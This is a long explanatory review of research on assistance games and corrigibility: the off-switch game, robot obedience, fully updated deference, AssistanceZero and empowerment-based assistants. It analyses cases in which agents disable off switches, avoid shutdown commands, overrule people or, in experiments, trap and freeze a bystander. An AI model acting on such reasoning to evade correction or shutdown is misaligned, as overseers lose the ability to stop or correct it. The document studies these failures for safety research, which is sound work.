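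Under the third answer, the agent can't alter the standards it serves, because they are the ones the person had at the start, but it can still change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is. The fourth answer is the counterfactual remedy again, with inaction as the safe policy, and it fails for Derek in the same way.

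The last answer is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. It allows influence when every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. A good teacher might pass this test. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the believer and the sceptic disagree about every showing. The mathematics can't determine which of them to trust, since, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe a story in which the influence seems desirable. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of the best policy will cover all such cases, but they are somewhat hopeful because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without one.

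*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preferences form partly through interaction with AI and treats alignment as the control of how they develop. It proposes, among other constraints, that the AI's influence should be bounded and that people should endorse the result on reflection. The requirements would be stricter for systems that persist, personalise or exert large influence. The paper does not present this as a complete solution. Bounding influence requires a baseline to measure it from. Carroll and colleagues use what the person would have come to want if the AI had done nothing. That may be very hard to estimate for someone who has relied on an assistant every day for years.

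## When does an agent that infers intent still accept correction?

An assistant that has misjudged what someone wants can do a lot of damage before it learns better, so people need to be able to stop it. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) used the word *corrigible* for agents that, among other things, tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist because, as Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. But an agent that is still unsure what people want has a reason to give way, because their attempt to stop it is evidence of what they want.

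### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person it serves. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. This yields U.
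- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it intends and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff. Suppose the human is rational and lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is positive. Waiting then yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides for itself must choose before it knows U, so it can expect at most max(E[U], 0). The average of the larger value is never less than the larger of the two averages, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

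For example, let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, stopping is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

This works only because her decision depends on U. If lightning stopped the robot 40 per cent of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

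People also make mistakes. If she decides wrongly one time in five, she approves a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which is still the best option. A more confident robot reaches a different answer:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Stop | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
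| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

In the second row, the robot bypasses a person who errs one time in five. At that error rate, it waits for the person only if its probability that the action is good is between 1/3 and 8/9. It switches itself off below that range and acts without asking above it. If its probability were 0.95, it would wait only for someone who erred less than about 9.5 per cent of the time, and at 0.99, less than 2 per cent.

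Deference therefore has two conditions. The robot must still be unsure whether its action is good, and the person must be reliable enough to improve on the robot's own judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the best alternative. π(U) is the probability that the principal lets the robot go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. A correction is any decision that differs from what the robot would have chosen alone. The last term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, and the first is what it gains because they don't. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero, and so does the gain.

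A robot should not always let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and consider it irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases by defining the problem relative to specific circumstances.

Designers can't secure deference by making a robot as unsure as possible, because it then can't tell which action to propose. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerated uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the result depends on an agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility function, and how to build one is a difficult open problem.

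### Orders that look like mistakes

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given, but a real assistant would become less uncertain as it learned. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to carry it out. Each order is evidence about what the person wants, though she sometimes gives the wrong one.

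"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders never errs. If she sometimes errs, a robot that always obeys can do no better than her own decisions, while one that sometimes overrules her can. The more she errs, the more she eventually gains from being overruled, although the robot also takes longer to learn from her. In the paper's example, a car should hand over control to an owner who takes the wheel because it's going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

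The kitchen robot becomes less obedient as it gathers evidence about what the person wants. With β = 2, two reaches for the kettle raised its probability for tea to 0.98. If she now asks for coffee, the probability falls only to 0.88, so the robot brings tea. It would have brought coffee if this request had been its first evidence about her. Suppose that over 100 mornings she asks for tea 88 times and coffee 12 times. She would then have to ask for coffee 77 times in a row before the robot brought her any. This works well if she always wants tea and sometimes misspeaks. But the model treats her preferences as fixed, so if she no longer wants tea, the robot will interpret her repeated requests for coffee as mistakes.

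A robot can also mistake a sensible order for a slip because it doesn't know about something the person giving the order cares about. Someone might ask for water instead of tea because she is about to have an operation, but a robot with no concept of surgery can't represent that reason. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots missing some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and that people could be better off with robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to help as much as possible. Designers should therefore err on the side of including extra features.

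Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model of human preferences is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail the check, its model is probably wrong, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing and just as well when none were.

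### Errors that the robot cannot detect

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that deference can fail when the designers have made a mistake, which is when an off switch is most useful. In his example, a hidden parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

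The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. Learning θ doesn't help, because the robot puts the right θ into the wrong formula. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5 units, more than the maximum gain of 2 units. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

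Carey then lets the designers hard-code obedience to a shutdown command. The person can now order the safe action and then order a shutdown. A sound robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores that order but obeys the shutdown command, so the average is 0.9. However, the faulty robot will take a route on which it never receives the shutdown command if one is available.

Designers could try to remove that motive by rewarding the robot for being switched off, but a large reward makes even a sound robot switch itself off before it has done anything useful. Another option, *utility indifference*, sets the reward to exactly what the robot expects to gain by continuing. Carey shows that a simple version is brittle. The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch takes a little effort, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit, such as being able to use the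 switch's parts for something else.

The check proposed by Milli and colleagues doesn't catch every error either. Carey imagines a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the check, but it will never shut down if shutting down is the good action.

This is consistent with the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot's model is right. Carey considers that assumption unrealistic because designers will have to use approximations. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could be described as an assistance game but doesn't give a design.

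Neth (2025) questions the theorem's other premises in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

An agent with a correct model can also be impossible to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants both new blocks at the side. The only other shape the robot considers has one at the side and one on top, added in either order. When she puts her block at the side, a robot that assumes she is just building reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half the time. If it started with a probability of 0.25 for her shape, it raises that only to 0.4, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting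 her block on top instead would also have spoiled her shape. If the robot starts with a probability above two thirds for the wrong shape, she has no move that corrects it.

A robot that expects her to teach does better. It reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. If the person is close to perfectly rational, this works from any starting belief that doesn't exclude her goal. But the robot can build the wrong shape for someone who isn't trying to teach, the error Milli and Dragan studied. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, even when its model is inaccurate, and so gives them more control.

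### An agent with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from whether the person switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this into a general objection.

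Suppose the robot in the first row of the table can learn U by watching people. If it watches first and acts only if the action is good, its expected utility is 6, compared with 3.2 if it defers to someone who errs one time in five. The robot will therefore disable its switch if disabling it and watching people reduce its expected utility by less than 2.8 in total.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the objection with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off, so it concludes that blue was wrong. It expects a guess between the other two to be right half the time, so accepting shutdown is better than guessing if people would then achieve more than half of what is possible on their own. But it expects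 to do better still by resisting shutdown, finding out which of the two they want and making that. People actually want neither, which the AI never considered.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the agent believe it can't learn the goal from watching people. That would also remove its reason to defer, which depends on people's actions being a good guide to the goal. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, an agent that maximises expected value acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had one fixed goal. An agent that foresees reaching this point has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

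An agent's initial uncertainty gives people no lasting protection if the agent ends up with a wrong goal. This matters little if the goal is right, because nobody would need to correct the agent.

Russell pointed out in the essay that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action to which the off-switch theorem applies. He argued that the AI should announce its plan and let people object, unless it is already certain what they will decide. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. This reply is weaker if people make mistakes. Someone who wrongly refuses one request in five lowers the value of watching from 6 to 4.8, so the robot prefers not to ask. Also, if a robot disables its off switch to watch safely, people still can't switch it off when it later acts.

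Russell's other main reply was that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero. If the prior excludes the exact truth but includes a goal close enough to give people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. He also rejected the charge that learning values only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He pointed out that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write an algorithm that finds it and prove that the algorithm is correct.

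Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to be certain. It stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, and then maximises the average. He expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently state. He agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that an AI with a slightly wrong rule wouldn't let anyone correct it.

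*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the central question as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports part of Yudkowsky's case by showing that some uncertainty remains however much behaviour the AI observes, but it doesn't show that acting on the average of the remaining possibilities would be disastrous. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent describes the value people receive. A learning rule might get the reward function 99.9 per cent right and still lose much more than 0.1 per cent of that value.

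### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2025) removes this assumption and finds that an agent assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

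| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The best plan is to run old-version code without asking and to ask about new-version code. Running old-version code is worth 1 on average. Asking about new-version code is worth 2.5 on average, because she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The plan's expected payoff is 1.75.

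Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions, when she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she sees the whole number, it asks about only one of the two types of code. She can now block only the harmful case of that type, and the assistant makes the best use of this by running the other type without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but oversight falls.

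Communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. But Garber and colleagues prove that letting it send a few more messages can make it defer less if it still can't convey everything. If instead she can tell the assistant everything she has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it never defers.

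These plans maximise the person's payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that one could still object to them because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. If so, the example shows how much payoff is lost by keeping her in control, since an assistant that always asks gives up 0.75 of a possible 1.75. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking does not itself reduce the payoff. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result requires this assumption. At a probability of 0.95, for instance, consulting someone who never errs raises the value only from 8.5 to 9.5, so a robot would bypass her if asking reduced the value by more than 1.

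Another approach is to specify directly what the agent should value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of this game.

### Preferences with gaps

A robot may also underestimate a person's reliability because of how it questions her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider options she can't compare, such as the careers of doctor and musician in the earlier example. If she must choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. They prove that a robot that assumes she can rank every option will mistake her inconsistency for error, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

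Suppose she errs 2 per cent of the time when she can compare the options, but she can't compare them in one question out of five and answers those at random. A robot that fits a complete ranking will count about half of the random answers as errors and estimate her error rate at 11.6 per cent. At a probability of 0.95 it defers only if the rate is below about 9.5 per cent, so it bypasses her. If it could record that she has no preference in those cases, it would estimate 2 per cent and defer.

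The proposed remedy is therefore to let the robot represent *incomplete preferences*, which leave some options unranked. This corrects the robot's estimate of the principal's reliability, but it doesn't affect an agent that has learned all it can or one with a sign error.

Benavoli and colleagues add a stronger requirement for shutdown. They build on *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), whose theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so means giving up something they value. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 units to a robot, it will disobey for a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the instruction *lexical priority*, meaning that the robot compares plans by their value for the task only if they are equally good at following the instruction.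 No task can then outweigh the instruction. The robot's preference for shutting down must also depend on what the person says, or it would want to be switched off when nobody had asked.

They acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from data, so designers would probably have to build it in. Strict priority could also cause trouble if a robot is never quite sure its switch works, because it would give up any amount of useful work to make the switch slightly more reliable, much as Cohen's reward maximiser would to protect its camera.

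## What happens when an assistance game is solved by a trained system?

Most guarantees about assistance games, including those about correction, assume the robot solves the game exactly. An exact solution is feasible for small examples like the kitchen with two drinks. Most earlier attempts to train assistants also used small games, played on grids with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals and then tested it with people.

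### A house that only one player can see

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells that each hold one of ten block types, including air. A person and an assistant can each move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. The goal parameter θ is a complete plan of a house. Only the person sees it, as a transparent blueprint. Both players gain 1 point when either places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 when either does so incorrectly.

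The plans come from an earlier project, CraftAssist, in which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down the larger ones and reserved some for testing, so the assistant had not seen any of the test houses before. Real houses are far more orderly than random arrangements of blocks, which makes it possible to infer what someone is building. Some help requires very little inference. An assistant that sees the outline of a foundation can dig out the middle, but it needs much more specific information to add the final decorations.

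### Someone to practise with

The assistant practised for about 8 million steps, far too many for human partners, so Laidlaw and colleagues used simulated people instead and compared eight versions. Two learned to build by maximising reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann-rational person of the kitchen examples. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people, who built 18 houses in total, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. The last three combined imitation with planning. They searched ahead for actions that would earn reward, but favoured actions to which an imitation model gave high probability.

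The table shows four of the eight. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what people did when they built alone.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House complete after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser that plans ahead | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitator | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
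| Imitator that plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the planning imitator typically assigned a probability of about 14 per cent to a person's next action, while the Boltzmann-like model assigned it about 1 in 200,000. Assistants that trained with the two reward maximisers also did worst when paired with other simulated people. This is evidence against relying on Boltzmann rationality in a task with thousands of possible actions.

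The plain imitator predicted people slightly better than the planning imitator, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The planning imitators produced the best assistants overall. Milli and Dragan similarly found that the model that predicts people best isn't always the most useful for inference.

### Predicting the plan and choosing a move

With the human model fixed, the assistant faces a single-player problem with a hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The resulting assistant built nothing useful. Its reward depended partly on the simulated person's actions, and even sensible guesses about the house were often wrong. The clearest pattern in early training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

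AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. One neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house
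- a probability for each action the person might take next

AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game both depend on θ, so AssistanceZero uses its predictions instead. The search picks a possible action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and works out the new arrangement of blocks. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house. Suppose a cell is 70 per cent likely to need a wooden block and otherwise should stay empty. The expected reward for placing the block is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. At 40 per cent it would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait. The network revises its prediction of the house after each imagined human action, so the search can take into account what the assistant would learn by waiting. The search repeats these steps 100 times for each decision in training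 and 20 times in the tests.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble stages of language model training. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other started from this predictor and learned to imitate the expert human helper. In the table, the simulated person is an imitator in the upper four rows and a planning imitator in the lower four.

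| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predictor of the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitator of the expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
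| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the person's work by about a quarter in the second setting, and the alternatives hardly reduced it. But the comparison was unequal. The imitator of the expert learned from recordings of only nine sessions with one helper, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the best from them. AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice, with the true plans available for scoring. The study also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a system's outputs supply the reward. Such judgements are hard to make here, since more than half of an assistant's actions are movements and it is hard to tell whether one step left is better than one step up.

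Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice attempt, they worked alone, with the imitator of the expert, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed by how well it learned from their corrections.

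### Where the reward came in

The finished assistant receives no reward while it helps someone. Its input is the history of the blocks and of both players' actions, as the definition of the game requires. But in training, the simulator had drawn the house itself, so it knew θ and could score every action against the true plan. This information shaped the assistant in several ways:

- The estimate of future reward learned from the scores that the two players actually received.
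- The prediction of the house learned from the true plans. Training raised the probability that the network gave to the real house.
- The search used a reward formula that the researchers had written, and the network's choice of actions learned to copy the search.
- The simulated person could see the plan and searched for actions that would earn reward.

AssistanceZero therefore infers intent from behaviour alone during use, but it learned to do this from a reward signal and a set of goals that its designers supplied. This is consistent with the theory, since an assistance game only requires that the assistant not observe θ during play. The result doesn't show, though, that such an assistant can be trained without a reward signal.

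The ambiguity of the box and the camera returns here, because in every practice game the blocks matched the plan exactly when the simulator recorded a match, so the scores could not show which of the two mattered. The ambiguity is harmless in this game because no arrangement of blocks can alter the simulator's memory. The search also uses a formula that refers to blocks and plans by design. However, the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off and let the network choose actions directly. In that form, the assistant has no explicit formula that fixes what it pursues, only habits that the reward produced. If a system trained this way could reach the machinery that scored it, its designers would need to know what the network had learned, because they could no longer rely on the definition of the game to rule out an interest in the score.

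The choice of training reward can also undo the properties that make assistance games attractive. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped PPO, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Training also requires a known goal for every practice game. A Minecraft house is stored as a file, so the simulator can compare the network's prediction with it cell by cell. No such file exists for what a family wants from its kitchen, so designers would have to write substitute goals, and the assistant would learn to recognise goals of that kind. An assistant trained only on houses would presumably mistake the first blocks of a bridge for part of a house.

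Rohin Shah draws a similar distinction between training and use. He likes assistance games as a tool for analysing how an AI system should behave once people are using it, but he is less sure what they contribute to training, when he expects people to take part in little or none of the system's experience. AssistanceZero fits this description, since real people supplied 18 recorded houses and a simulated person supplied the rest.

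### A proposal for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same approach could replace reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would read the description and play the user, while the assistant would have to work out the task from the conversation. Another model would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished program must pass, some of them hidden from the user.

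The paper predicts two benefits. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation and not on how good a single reply looks. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the user's false belief that the task was complete would not change the judge's verdict. A hidden test would likewise reward the assistant for fixing a bug that the user hadn't noticed. The paper outlines this as future work and reports no experiment on it.

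Under the proposal, the reward signal would no longer come from the person the assistant is trying to please, which removes one motive for flattery or deception. It would come from a judge's verdict instead, so the assistant could still earn reward by misleading the judge. A program can also pass every test without doing what its user needs. The assistant would learn to infer intent, but the judge would still decide what counted as a correct inference.

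### Choosing a convention instead of learning one

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot calculates what a person's action means by reasoning about a short chain of imagined players, without any training. In the earlier block-stack example, the person wanted both new blocks at the side, rather than one at the side and one on top. A robot that assumed she was just building could raise its probability for her shape only from 0.25 to 0.4.

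Such a robot faces a limit however rational it takes her to be. If b is its initial probability for her goal, the limit for two goals is

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

Here k is the number of equally good first actions for someone with her goal, and m is the number for someone with the other goal. Every first action that is good for her goal is also good for the other one. In the example, k = 1 and m = 2.

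Their method, *pragmatic-pedagogic best response*, breaks the tie in four steps:

1. Model a person who builds as if she were alone.
2. Model a naive robot that expects such a person and usually, but not always, chooses the best reply.
3. Model a teacher who chooses her block by predicting the naive robot's reply.
4. Have the real robot interpret the person's action as the teacher's.

If each correct block earns 1 point, each wrong one loses 1, and the naive robot has a reliability of β = 1, the robot places its block at the side 40 per cent of the time after the teacher places one there, and 88 per cent of the time after she places one on top. A teacher who wants both blocks at the side therefore expects 0.80 points if she starts at the side and −0.24 if she starts on top. A teacher who wants the mixed shape expects 1.20 points if she starts at the side and 1.76 if she starts on top, because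 the naive robot will then probably finish the shape correctly. The best first move now depends on the teacher's goal. If the real robot assumes the teacher has a reliability of β = 2, seeing her place a block at the side raises its probability that she wants both blocks there from 0.25 to 0.55, just enough for it to build the right shape. With β = 5, the probability rises to 0.86.

The person's first move can be a signal only because the naive robot occasionally makes mistakes. If it always chose the best reply, both first moves would lead to the same score for either goal. When the robot initially gives the person's shape a probability below one third, the difference in score between the moves shrinks exponentially as the naive robot becomes more reliable, and the person has to be correspondingly more precise to exploit it.

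Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit of perfect rationality, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game if two conditions hold. Every goal must have at least one first action that is best for that goal and no other, and using that action as a signal must not reduce what the human and robot can achieve together. Their algorithm checks both conditions and reports when they fail. It is fast because the computation grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

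But the conditions are demanding. A separate action for every goal requires at least as many actions as goals, and the Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions for 10^400 goals, so no single block could identify a house. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the cases where an action only narrows down the possible goals. They tested the method by calculation on the two shapes and report no trial with people, so it is unknown whether anyone would adopt the convention without being told about it. Although the method involves no reward signal, the robot also needs a list of possible goals and a reward function for each, so the designers still have to supply the set of goals.

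### Helping without inferring a goal

If the list of goals is the weak point, an assistant might do without one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that it instead increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much she can control what happens. Formally, empowerment is the most information that her next few actions could carry about the state they lead to. When each action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach, so she has 3 bits if she can reach eight rooms and 1 bit if she can reach two. An assistant that opens doors for her is useful without knowing which room she wants to reach.

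Du and colleagues compared an empowerment assistant with assistants that inferred the person's goal, using a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person and the assistant could move them. When blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, a goal-inferring assistant succeeded in all 100 trials if it had a list of two possible goals that included the true one. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 per cent when it considered every cell a possible goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inferring assistant had the two-goal list that included the true goal.

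The failures show how a wrong list can stop an agent from learning. The assistant sometimes moved a block onto the person's true goal. She then walked up to the block and waited beside it. This gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither did anything useful again. An assistant trying to increase her empowerment would have moved the block.

Du and colleagues had twenty people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft between two flags with the help of an automatic copilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the program instead simulated ten random action sequences from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also received a bonus for this variation. The second copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft. But when the bonus was too large,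 the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have ended the player's options.

This training also used reward, which both copilots earned for landing at the flags even though they couldn't see where the flags were. The empowerment measure was added to that reward. The experiment shows that preserving control can improve an assistant, but not that it can replace information about the goal. The empowerment measure would offer little guidance in the Minecraft game, because a player who has unlimited blocks and can break whatever she places can still build almost any structure.

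Later work mostly changed how researchers estimate a person's control. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) counted the states another agent could reach, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate empowerment in larger environments. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) extended the measure to estimate how much language-model agents control, which is a different task from training those agents to preserve a user's options.

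### The person whom nobody is helping

These methods usually assume that the assistant and its user are alone. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander with her own goal who moves around the same small grid. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less control than she would have with an assistant that acted at random.

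| What the assistant could do | Layouts where empowering the user disempowered the bystander | Layouts where serving the user's inferred goal did |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows. The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another left a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated her movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant assumed she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop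 her.

The 96 per cent also reflects what the user wanted. She earned reward only for reaching her own goal, and an assistant that infers such a goal correctly has no reason to spare anyone else. A real user might well mind if her assistant immobilised a stranger. But the assistant would account for this only if its designers had included such concerns among the possible goals, and if her behaviour or the assistant's prior indicated them.

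Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one gave her more control in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the researchers chose the equal weighting themselves.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, work out a theory of how an agent might make this trade-off among many people. Their agent forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. For each goal that a person might have, it estimates the probability V that she could achieve it, and defines her power as

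W = log₂ Σ V²

The sum runs over all of a person's possible goals. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, her power is 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, she has four possible goals and can achieve each with probability one half, so her power is 0. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives the agent a reason to make the results of people's choices reliable.

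The agent sums −2^(−W) across everyone, where W is a person's power in bits. This protects a person's last choice, because reducing her power from 1 bit to 0 lowers the sum by 0.5, and no increase for someone who already has at least 1 bit can raise it by that much. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that an agent that pursues such a measure without fully maximising it might be safer than one with a goal based directly on utility.

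The agent still needs a human model to estimate what a person could achieve. This model makes assumptions about how rationally she acts, which habits and social norms she follows, and what she expects other people to do. The agent's designers also have to specify which possible goals count. An error in these assumptions could make the agent overestimate how much control people have and so fail to notice that they are losing it, though it would no longer make the agent serve the wrong goal.

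## Does a language model that understands an intention pursue it?

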